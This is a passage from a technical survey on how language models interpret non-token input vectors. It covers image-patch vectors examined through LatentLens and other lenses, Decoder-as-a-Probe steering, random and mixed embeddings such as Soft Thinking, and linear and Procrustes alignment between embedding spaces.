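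To find out where image vectors land, researchers compare them with vectors whose meaning they already know and check whether the closest ones match the image. The result depends heavily on which vectors they use for comparison. Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly found that image vectors don't resemble words. In 2026, Krojer and colleagues compared image vectors with vectors for words in the context of a sentence, and found that most image vectors do resemble words.

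### Three lenses

A language model of this size has about 30 layers. The vector at each position starts as a token embedding, and every layer adds an update that depends on the text so far. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in "the river bank" differs from the one in "the savings bank". A vector that reflects the surrounding text in this way is a contextual representation of the word. After the last layer, an output matrix with one row per token turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

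Researchers have used three methods, or lenses, to describe an image vector h in words. Each scores h against a set of reference vectors and returns the words for the best matches, usually the top five.

EmbeddingLens scores each token by the cosine between h and the token's row in the embedding table E₀.

LogitLens uses the output matrix instead. It treats h as if it had already passed through the last layer and scores each token t by the dot product wₜ·h, where wₜ is the matrix's row for t. The model uses this matrix to predict the next token, so LogitLens often returns a word that would come next. For a picture that contained the written word "couch", it returned "potato".

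LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced, uses contextual representations:

1. Run about three million short descriptions of parts of pictures, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model as ordinary text.
2. Store the resulting vectors from eight of the model's layers, for up to 20 occurrences of each token.
3. Compute the cosine between h and every stored vector, whichever layer it came from.
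4. Return the words with the highest cosines, along with the descriptions that contain them.

The stored vectors take up about 26 gigabytes per language model, but a random 1% of them works almost as well.

### What researchers found before LatentLens

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, examined the version of LiMBeR that connects BEIT to GPT-J. For 1,000 photographs, they found the five token embeddings nearest to each mapped patch and used CLIP to score how well those tokens fitted the picture. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human descriptions. By this measure, the mapped vectors were no closer than random vectors to words for what the pictures showed.

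The team concluded that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J, and looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron is a unit that adds a fixed vector to a position when active. One neuron in layer 14 responds to pictures of horses and makes words such as "horses" and "racing" more likely in the output. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The result shows that neurons trained only on text help to turn pictures into words, although some drop was inevitable because the team had chosen the neurons for their estimated effect on that noun.

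*Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) extended the question to video and sound, using frozen models with up to 7 billion parameters. It found that each kind of input occupies its own narrow cone of directions, separate from the cone for text. In one model, the typical cosine between a picture's vectors and its caption's was only about 0.1, but it rose to about 0.45 in the updates that the layers compute. The models also used much the same weights for the different kinds of input. Shukor and Cord concluded that a language model can process vectors unlike those of text mainly because of its architecture.

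Their main measure compares the average of all the patches with the average of all the words, so it could miss a close match between one patch and one word. Krojer and colleagues ran their own experiments on these cones and came to think earlier accounts had oversimplified them.

In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the adapter extracts the relevant features of a picture. They trained the adapter of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, on four specialised classification tasks while keeping its language model frozen. They also trained a separate classifier on the adapter's output to measure how much information about the categories it contained. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false detections.

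| Task | Model's answers, before | Model's answers, after | Separate classifier, before | Separate classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Textures | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Skin diseases | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Disaster photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The model's answers improved while the vectors became less informative to the classifier. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model, not the adapter, identifies the relevant features.

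However, an adapter can only keep, lose or rearrange the information about a picture that the encoder's vectors already contain. Since the language model was frozen, the answers must have improved because training moved the vectors to places where the model could use that information. Where the vectors land therefore matters a great deal, but the classifier can't show where that is, because it learns to classify them wherever they lie.

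### Most image vectors resemble words in context

Krojer and colleagues trained nine adapters, one for each pairing of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B). Only the adapter changed during training. They also examined six off-the-shelf models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

GPT-5 judged the words that each of the three lenses produced for 100 random patches at each of several layers. Each time, it was given the picture with the patch marked and the five words from one lens. The vector counted as interpretable if GPT-5 decided that at least one word described something in the patch, an associated idea, or something elsewhere in the picture.

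| Lens | Compares the image vector with | Interpretable vectors |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | words in sentences, at eight layers | 68% |
| EmbeddingLens | token embeddings | 32% |
| LogitLens | rows of the output matrix | 24% |

These figures are averages over all 15 models and all the layers tested. In the nine controlled pairings, LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% from the input to the last layer. LogitLens scored below 25% in the early layers and much higher near the output of some models.

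EmbeddingLens made 34% to 62% of the vectors interpretable with OLMo, but fewer than 20% with Qwen2. The conclusion about whether image vectors lie near the right tokens could therefore have depended on which language model was tested.

To check the judge, the team labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 84.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, so the judge achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.68). This agreement is good enough to compare lenses, but it doesn't make the judge's standard strict.

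Two of the team's experiments show that the standard is lenient. After only 100 training steps, when the adapter had learned almost nothing, 12% of the vectors counted as interpretable. The team also trained an adapter only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. The judge still accepted 38% of its vectors because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

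Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, applied a much stricter test. They used EmbeddingLens (under the name EmbedLens) on patches within a labelled object, and counted a success only if the object's label was among the five nearest tokens. About 2% of the patches passed at the input, and about 10% passed after the seventh layer. A patch of a dog's ear whose nearest words are "furry" and "brown" would fail this test but pass the one that Krojer and colleagues used.

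Many patch vectors may carry no content specific to their image. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the vectors entering the language model are nearly the same for every image. In LLaVA-1.5, removing the largest group of these raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other vectors lowered it to 50.1.

### The effect of the adapter and the training task

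Krojer and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time for the OLMo and CLIP pairing. The last column shows how many of the five words nearest to a patch stayed the same as in the original run.

| Change | Interpretable vectors | Words shared, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear adapter instead of three layers | 72.1% | 2.1 |
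| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Training on "top" or "bottom" only | 38.1% | 0.0 |

A linear map did as well as a three-layer network, so the image vectors didn't need a complicated transformation to end up near suitable words. This partly supports the similar-geometry explanation. The DINOv2 results also partly support it, because that encoder was never trained on text and its vectors were about as interpretable as those of the other encoders.

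The last row is evidence against a simple match between the encoder's space and the language model's. With the same encoder and language model, an adapter trained on a task that needed almost no language put its vectors somewhere else. Training on captioning evidently moves them toward descriptive words. Even with the same task, a new random seed changed half of the nearest words, so the two spaces don't determine a single correct location for each patch.

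LatentLens reports that the mapped vectors tend to point in the direction the language model uses for the corresponding word in a sentence. This suggests that they are less arbitrary than the flexible-decoder explanation allows, since under that explanation the adapter can use any input vector that produces the right word.

The resemblance is limited, though. In several pairings, the cosine between an image vector in layer 16 and its nearest word in context was typically about 0.15 to 0.2 or about 0.35 to 0.4. For comparison, a vector's best match among several million random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09. The LatentLens matches are clearly better than that, but real vectors aren't spread out at random, so the true baseline is probably higher. The first EmbeddingLens matches the team examined, with OLMo and CLIP, had cosines of only about 0.07 to 0.15.

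Some nearest neighbours are also artefacts. LatentLens made only 33% to 35% of the vectors interpretable in two of the larger off-the-shelf models. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced much of the problem to "hub" neighbours, a few stored vectors that are closest to most patches regardless of the image. Putting every dimension on a common scale removed the hubs and raised the figures to roughly 50% to 80%. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) repeated the method on four models and found that some of the nearest neighbours were blank spaces. Its own lens scored at least as well as LatentLens, so 68% may still be too low by the same judge's standard.

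### Why the middle layers match best

LatentLens searches several layers at once, so it also shows which layer's text an image vector most resembles. For image vectors at the input, most of the nearest neighbours came from the middle of the model, not from the earliest layers as one would expect. With OLMo and SigLIP, they came mainly from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, they came from layer 16, wherever in the model the image vector was. All six off-the-shelf models showed a similar jump, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap.

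This would explain why EmbeddingLens finds so little. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, and many tokens are only fragments of words. By the middle layers, the language model has combined the fragments and used the context to work out what they mean. An image encoder also combines information from the whole image to produce each patch's vector, so that vector matches a word in context more naturally than a token on its own.

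Vector length offers another part of the explanation. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. Each layer normalises a vector before computing its update, so the size of the update depends little on the vector's length. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a text vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original. For an image vector of length 50, a perpendicular update of the same size leaves a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

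The measurements fit this account. The cosine similarity between a text vector and its starting point often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image vectors it often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers. If the early layers barely change an image vector, it has to enter the model in a form that the middle layers can already use.

Fan and colleagues shortened LLaVA-1.5's image vectors by a factor of 100. The early layers then began to transform them much as they transform text, and the model understood pictures less well. This result alone is weak evidence that the early layers add little to image vectors, because the model had trained with long vectors and any sudden change might have harmed it. But they also trained versions in which the image vectors skip the early layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the vectors entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer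 10, compared with the usual 52.7. The early layers evidently do little useful processing of image vectors.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model with a linear adapter. It examined the image vectors with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into recognisable features, and found that the image vectors came to resemble language features only in the middle and later layers.

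The two findings may be compatible. Each sparse autoencoder is trained on the language model's text activations at one layer. If an image vector resembles layer-8 text activations from the start, it will be unlike the training data of a layer-1 autoencoder but similar to that of a layer-8 autoencoder, even if the vector has hardly changed between those layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the delay does not occur in every language model.

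The Mid-Layer Leap is also compatible with the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues found. A vector can carry the meaning of "horse" in context when it enters the model, and the model can still need its own neurons to turn that meaning into the next word of a caption. LatentLens calls into question their inference, based on token embeddings alone, that the vectors have no readable meaning at the input. Applying LatentLens to BEIT and GPT-J, neither of which was among the nine pairings, would test that inference directly.

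### Resembling a word and making the model say it

An image vector's closeness to the word "yellow" may have no effect on the model's answers. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown such an effect. They tried deleting either the interpretable or the uninterpretable vectors, but some models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to report.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, start from the model's answers instead. Their method, published in November 2026, works out which changes to the image vectors would change the answer to a particular question:

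1. Choose a question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?"
2. Give the model a picture of an object, and use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in the object's average image vector v would change the vector that the model uses to choose its answer. The result is a matrix, J.
3. Average J over a few pictures, and let v₀ be the average of their image vectors.
4. Score each possible answer t for a new object as wₜ·J(v − v₀), where wₜ is again the answer's row in the output matrix.

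The score for "yellow" rises fastest in the direction Jᵀw_yellow. The team adds a multiple of Jᵀ(w_pink − w_yellow) to the taxi's image vectors to make the model treat a yellow taxi as pink.

They compared the method with EmbeddingLens and linear classifiers, using Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model that takes images and text. "Reading" means naming an object's colour from its image vectors, and "steering" means changing those vectors so that the model names a chosen colour. The familiar colours are the four they used to estimate J or train the classifier.

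| Method | Reading, familiar colours | Reading, new colours | Steering, familiar colours | Steering, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | 51.7% | 25.5% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Linear classifier, 16 pictures per colour | 55.0% | – | 26.0% | – |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, 1 picture per colour | 69.3% | 44.3% | 75.2% | 23.0% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, 16 pictures per colour | 72.5% | 51.2% | 83.5% | 25.2% |
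| The model's own answers | 90.0% | 72.1% | – | – |

EmbeddingLens picked the right colour out of four about half the time, twice the rate of guessing. But moving the image vectors towards a colour's token embedding almost never changed the model's answer.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the token embedding of "yellow" is (1, 0), and the model's score for answering "yellow" is 0.1 times the first number in the image vector plus 2 times the second. Image vectors of yellow objects tend to have high values for both numbers, so their cosine with (1, 0) helps to detect yellow. But adding (1, 0) to an image vector raises the score by only 0.1, compared with 2 for adding (0, 1).

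The steering results are strong evidence that the directions from Decoder-as-a-Probe affect the model's output. Steering with them also has few side effects. With every method adjusted to succeed 40% of the time across a wide range of attributes, Decoder-as-a-Probe steering changed the model's name for the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the linear classifier.

However, the shifts are large. In the table, the added vector is as long as the object's average image vector. The method is also only a linear approximation of a nonlinear model. With 200 candidate words for an attribute, the method's top choice matched the model's answer less than a third of the time.

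The comparison with EmbeddingLens is also limited because Qwen3-VL's language model was trained on pictures, so it may have learned to use directions that would not affect a frozen model. The experiment didn't include LatentLens either, so contextual representations might steer the model better than token embeddings do. Someone could test this by moving a patch's vector from one word's contextual representation towards another's and asking the model what the image shows. Krojer and colleagues expect that this would often change the answer.

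In Decoder-as-a-Probe, De Senneville and colleagues also made a series of 11 pictures in which an object gradually changes from yellow through orange to red. The image vectors moved steadily along the directions for those colours instead of jumping between categories. Image vectors can apparently represent intermediate shades for which the vocabulary may have no separate token.

These results may not carry over to the vectors that describe films and clinical trials. A language model receives hundreds of vectors for a photograph, and each one needs to resemble only a word or two. ctELM receives a single vector for a whole trial. That vector has to represent the disease, the drug, the participants and the design, and no single word in a caption closely matches all of these.

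However, a contextual representation can summarise more than one word, because the vector at the end of a passage can draw on everything before it. Researchers could run thousands of trial abstracts through ctELM's language model, store the vectors from the end of each, and find those closest to the adapter's output for a new trial. If the nearest abstracts described similar trials, the adapter would be placing a trial near where the model represents a text about it.

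## What language models say about points between their own tokens

A language model continues any vector of the right length with fluent text, whether or not the vector carries information. To judge whether an adapter has conveyed something, it helps to know how a model responds to an unfamiliar vector in its prompt without any added training. Researchers have tried this with random vectors, averages of two words and weighted mixtures of many words. Random vectors mostly produce a few vague definitions, and models often respond to mixtures as if they contained only their largest component.

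### A thin shell of tokens

In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Matthew Watkins studied GPT-J, the text-only model that LiMBeR also used. The average of its 50,257 token embeddings, called the centroid, lies a distance of 1.72 from the origin (the vector of all zeros). About 95% of the tokens lie at distances between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, in a thin shell around it.

Watkins first thought training had produced this shell, but accepted commenters' explanation that random points in 4,096 dimensions also form one, because a squared distance is the sum of thousands of small terms whose variations largely cancel. The distances between tokens also fit this explanation. Two points at distance 1 from the centroid in perpendicular directions are √2, or about 1.414, apart, and the average distance between two GPT-J tokens is 1.419.

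One commenter was surprised that the centroid was so far from the origin. This distance means that all the tokens share a large common component, so the cosine between two typical tokens is about 1.72² / (1.72² + 1²), or 0.75, even if the words are unrelated. A high cosine with a GPT-J token is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning unless the centroid is subtracted first.

### Definitions of vectors that are not words

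Watkins then inserted vectors that belonged to no token into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and had GPT-J complete it. The main survey used 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.02 to about 22,000. A few themes recurred, and they varied with distance.

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
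| 0.5 | "a person who is a member of a group" |
| 1, where the real tokens lie | members of groups, people with power, states of being, being able to do something |
| 2 to 200 | also small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, pieces of cloth or metal |
| Above 500 | members of a group with some common characteristic |

In a later experiment, Watkins drew 1,000 random points from the shell that holds nearly all the tokens. About 94% of the definitions the model gave for these points fell into four themes: belonging to a group, being able to do something, making something, and being in some state. Being at the right distance did not make a vector meaningful, so rescaling an adapter's output to the typical length of a token embedding can't be enough to make it readable.

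The prompt's wording also affected the definitions. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions very close to the centroid were "to be" or "to become", with no mention of groups. This suggests that much of the text comes from patterns the model learned for how definitions are written.

### Is layer normalisation responsible?

Several commenters objected that Watkins had ignored layer normalisation, which makes a layer's update depend little on a vector's length. In GPT-J, layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give the same result.

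*Mapping the semantic void II* partly supports the objection. Watkins sampled points along straight lines from the centroid through the embeddings of ten words. On the line through "broccoli", GPT-J described a vegetable or plant at every sampled distance from 0.53 to about 145, so distance hardly affected the meaning over that range. Closer to the centroid and beyond 145, the definitions were instead about members of groups.

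One reader suggested how normalisation could cause the change at large distances:

1. An early part of the model marks a position as the word to be defined.
2. A later part looks for that mark and copies the word's meaning to the place where the definition will begin.
3. As with long image vectors, an update of ordinary size barely changes a vector that is hundreds of times longer than usual, so the mark is almost lost.
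4. The later part finds no word to define, so the model writes a generic definition.

Near the centroid, the vector contains too little of any particular word, and the result is the same. The reader described the model as trying to define "a token that isn't there". Watkins called this the best explanation so far, but the reader had not tested it. One test would be to enlarge the early layers' updates in proportion to the vector's length. If the explanation is right, a "broccoli" vector at a distance of 1,000 should then produce a vegetable again.

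Watkins disputed the simpler claim that the definitions are a side effect of normalisation. When asked for a typical definition of '', with nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J wrote "A person who is a member of a group." That prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so a vector of unusual length could not have caused the answer. Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported getting the same answer.

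The reply shows that the model can produce these definitions without normalisation, but it fits the reader's explanation well. Normalisation may be one way to make a vector look like a missing word, which the model then defines with its default guess.

Watkins later ran the experiment on fifteen other open models with about 0.1 to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA and Mistral. Group membership was again by far the most common theme. Eight of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, defined at least one vector as a person who was "not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". Two of the Pythia models also gave that definition for the empty string.

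Such a specific phrase can be explained by how the models choose words, without supposing a hidden message. They were set to choose the most probable next word, or nearly so. After "a person who is not a member of the", "Church" is a likely word, and each later word is likely after the ones before it, even though few definitions contain the whole phrase. Models trained on similar web text should tend to produce similar phrases.

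These results give a baseline for adapters. A fluent answer is not evidence that a model has understood a vector. However, the default answers are vague, while ctELM usually names the right condition and class of drug.

### From "radio" to "laundry"

In the second post, Watkins also moved in ten steps between every pair of the ten words. GPT-J always output its most probable next token. The table shows one path.

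| Step | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | "a broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves to convey information" |
| 4 | a broadcast medium other than cable or satellite |
| 5 | a broadcast station with an officially allocated frequency |
| 6 | "a place where people go to buy or sell things" |
| 7 | "a place where clothes are washed" |
| 8 to 9 | "to wash or cleanse by means of water" |
| 10 | "to wash or clean clothes" |

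Most paths had a fairly sharp border near the middle, with one word's meaning on each side. Watkins found only a few of the stranger blends he had hoped for. Between "Laos" and "trumpet", GPT-J defined a kind of trumpet used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. Between "purple" and "trumpet", it described a trumpet-shaped flower, usually red or purple.

The sharp borders may exaggerate how suddenly the model changes. If the probability of a laundry definition rises from 45% to 55%, a program that always picks the most likely word will switch entirely to that definition. Reporting the probabilities at each step would show whether the change was gradual.

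Some midpoints produced a definition that suited neither word. For example, the midpoint between "purple" and "radio" produced "a person who is not a member of a particular group". This may happen because both words are too weak at the midpoint, which contains each at half strength relative to the centroid. On the lines through single words, GPT-J no longer gave a word's meaning when its strength fell below a threshold, which ranged from about 0.48 to 0.64 for different words.

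Averaging shortens vectors in other models too. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Vectors halfway between the mask's embedding and a mixture of the embeddings of the four most likely tokens were shorter than both endpoints at 99.4% of positions.

### Apples, bananas and "green"

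*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) looked at probabilities instead of only the most likely text. The researchers moved gradually from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas" and put each intermediate vector into several prompts. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi-3, Gemma, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

- **Are they red?** The answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no".
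- **Are they a fruit?** Llama 3 said "yes" all the way along.
- **What is their most common colour?** Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 gave "green" for vectors in the middle.
- **Repeat the word.** The models produced words related to apples and bananas, and no third word.

Other pairs gave similar results. A vector between "cats" and "dogs" was always treated as an animal, but whether that animal meowed depended on the vector's position. Marro and colleagues conclude that points between tokens have meaning for language models, and that this meaning often conflicts with human intuition. In their view, the models' knowledge includes the existence of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

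The smooth changes are weak evidence for that conclusion. A language model is a continuous function of its input vectors, so its probabilities cannot jump, whatever the vectors mean. The fruit question is also a weak test of the intermediate vector, because "yes" is correct at both ends.

"Green" is the most interesting answer, but it doesn't require an intermediate fruit. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, works out what would happen if a model carried a mixture through all its layers without distortion. The model's final scores would then be weighted averages of the scores for the two words. The softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, turns this into

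q(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w · q_B(y)^(1−w)

Here q_A and q_B are the probabilities of an answer y after each word alone, and w is the weight on the first word. The formula favours answers that are acceptable for both words. The percentages below are invented to illustrate it.

| Colour | After "apples" | After "bananas" | After an undistorted half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 5% | 26% |
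| Green | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Yellow | 5% | 70% | 29% |

The model's top answer is green, although green is not its top answer for either fruit. Apples and bananas can both be green, so the model could reach this answer from what it knows about the two real fruits.

Marro and colleagues also varied how much weight the model's attention gave to a token, which they call its duration. As they shortened the four tokens in "apple apple apple apple" and asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence mentioned, its answer fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. The models evidently respond in an orderly way to some inputs that cannot occur in text.

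### Soft Thinking

Mixtures of tokens also have a practical use. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token, picks one and discards the rest. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, skip the choice and feed back a weighted average of the token embeddings:

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

The model's next input is an average of the embeddings of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. If "add" has a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". This is meant to let the model explore both options at once. The method needs no training. Long runs of unfamiliar vectors can make the model repeat itself, so the method stops the reasoning early once the model has been confident for several steps.

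Zhang and colleagues report that Soft Thinking raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions by 2.48 percentage points with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and by less with another model of the same size. About two thirds of the larger gain came from a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 questions, where Soft Thinking answered about two more correctly, which is too few to establish an improvement.

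*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used Zhang and colleagues' code to test the method on eight sets of questions about mathematics, science and programming. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Tokens drawn at random by probability | Always the likeliest token | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
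| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary random sampling with all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on the full mixture, on its most likely token alone and on its second most likely token alone. The predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the most likely token and usually very different from those from the second.

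Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same pattern. In QwQ-32B, the internal vectors produced by a mixture and by its most likely token alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. But the mixtures' average entropy was only 0.18, about that of a 96-to-4 split between two tokens, so replacing a mixture with its most likely token usually changed the input very little.

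More balanced mixtures are a better test. Wu and colleagues selected steps where the two most likely tokens led to different continuations, and gave those tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Using LogitLens, they found words associated with both tokens in the first two or three layers, but mostly words associated with the 0.6 token in later layers.

Adding random noise to the weights improved the results, and Wu and colleagues report that the noisy version also outperformed ordinary reasoning. Noise sometimes gives a different token the largest weight, so part of the benefit may come from following more varied single paths rather than from following several at once.

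### Why the largest component wins

Backour studied the collapse with simpler questions. In one test, a vector made of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky" replaced a word, and the model had to name its colour. If the model had processed the vector as a mixture, it would have given red a probability of 50%. Averaged over six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the model gave the colour of the half-weighted word a probability of 99.5%.

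A larger test used 1,000 word pairs, such as "lava" and "fridge" with the question of whether the thing is hot or cold. Backour measured how far the model's internal vector moved from one word's vector towards the other's as the mixing weights changed. A score of 1 means the movement matched the mixing weights exactly, and 0 means the vector switched abruptly at 50%. The untrained models have the same design but random parameters.

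| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The design distorts mixtures somewhat, and training distorts them much more. The collapse is worse in larger models, which may help explain why Marro and colleagues saw smoother changes in their older, mid-sized models. But the two tests used different words and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

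During reasoning, the softmax also causes a problem because each step's output determines the next mixture. Suppose each of two tokens makes its own continuation 55 times as likely as the other's. Even if the layers preserved the mixture perfectly, Backour's formula implies that a weight of 60% on one token would grow to 69%, 82%, 93% and 97% over four steps. If the ratio is below about 7 to 1, a 70-to-30 mixture and a 30-to-70 mixture both move towards an even split, and the difference between them disappears. In the two models Backour measured, the ratios were mostly high enough for the larger weight to grow.

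Training can teach a model to use vectors that hold several possibilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut, a method that trains a model to reason by feeding its last internal vector back in as the next input. In four models already trained on ordinary text, removing these vectors lowered accuracy on a logic task by at most one point. In a small two-layer model trained from scratch on a similar task, removing them cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. The vectors in models trained from scratch also showed signs of holding several possible next steps at once.

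Proponents of mixtures have argued that they resemble the inputs a model already handles, because every mixture lies in the region enclosed by the token embeddings. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason with such mixtures, cautions that a model can't interpret every point in that region equally well. For example, GPT-J defined Watkins's centroid, an equal mixture of all 50,257 tokens, much as it defined an empty string.

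These failures are not direct evidence about averages of films or clinical trials. A mixture of "blood" and "grass" combines the model's vectors for two separate words. ctELM averages trials in the encoder's space, where the point between two trials may be close to a third real trial, and its language model was trained on vectors from that space. Still, the tendency to follow one component of a mixture is another reason to score an averaged trial's text against each parent separately.

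## Translating between embedding spaces without generating text

An adapter trained through a language model may have learned only to produce vectors that trigger the right words. Researchers can rule this out by fitting one set of vectors directly to another, as Kielian and colleagues did with the token embeddings of two language models. These fits give good evidence that different text encoders arrange meanings in similar ways, and that language models from the same family do too. The evidence that pictures and text are arranged similarly is much weaker.

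### Least squares and rotations

Suppose two encoders have embedded the same n texts. The first gives text i the vector xᵢ, and the second gives it yᵢ. The least-squares method finds the matrix W with the smallest total squared error:

E(W) = Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

If the x vectors span their whole space, a single formula gives the answer:

W = (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

A small error shows that the first encoder's vectors predict the second's. But this matrix may stretch some directions and flatten others, so the distances between texts could still differ a great deal between the two encoders.

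The orthogonal Procrustes method is stricter. It allows only rotations and reflections, which are the matrices with WᵀW = I. These don't change the length of xᵢ, so

‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖yᵢ‖² − 2yᵢ·Wxᵢ

Only the last term depends on W, so the best W maximizes the sum of the dot products yᵢ·Wxᵢ. The singular value decomposition of the matrix Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ is USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with nonnegative entries. Dropping S gives the best W, which is UVᵀ.

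A rotation preserves every dot product, because

(Wx)·(Wz) = xᵀWᵀWz = x·z

A rotation preserves dot products, and therefore also lengths, distances and angles. Conversely, if two sets of vectors in spaces of the same dimension have identical dot products, some rotation or reflection maps one set exactly onto the other. The strongest form of the similar-geometry explanation therefore predicts a good Procrustes fit.

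The table shows four words in three invented two-dimensional spaces. The first three words are for fitting a map from Space A, and "dog" is for testing it.

| Word | Space A | Space B | Space C |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) |
| cat | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | (1, 0) |
| puppy | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| dog (held out) | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1) |

A quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), maps the first three words from Space A exactly onto Space B. It predicts (−2, 1) for "dog", which is correct.

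The positions in Space C are arbitrary, and no rotation fits them. But a linear map with a constant does:

f(a, b) = (−1.5a + b + 3.5, −0.5a − 2b + 5.5)

It also matches all three words exactly, but it puts "dog" at (4, 1), which is 5.4 away from the correct position. The map has six adjustable numbers, and three points in two dimensions give six equations, so the perfect fit was guaranteed.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with real embeddings. A linear map from 1,024 dimensions can match 1,000 independent vectors even to random targets. Least squares still explains about half the variance of random targets with 2,048 pairs, and about 1% with 102,400 pairs.

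Rotations have much less freedom, but they can still fit pairs that have no real correspondence. A hundred random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so any two such sets have nearly the same pairwise distances, and the best rotation would match them with an average cosine of about 0.99. Showing that a map has found a real correspondence therefore requires testing it on pairs left out of the fit.

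### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that correspondences between embedding spaces should become more common as models improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly converge on a model of the reality behind them.

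Their theoretical argument starts with an idealised world of separate events, which pictures and captions both record without losing information. Certain models learn which observations tend to occur close together. When such a model is fully trained, the dot product of two observations equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

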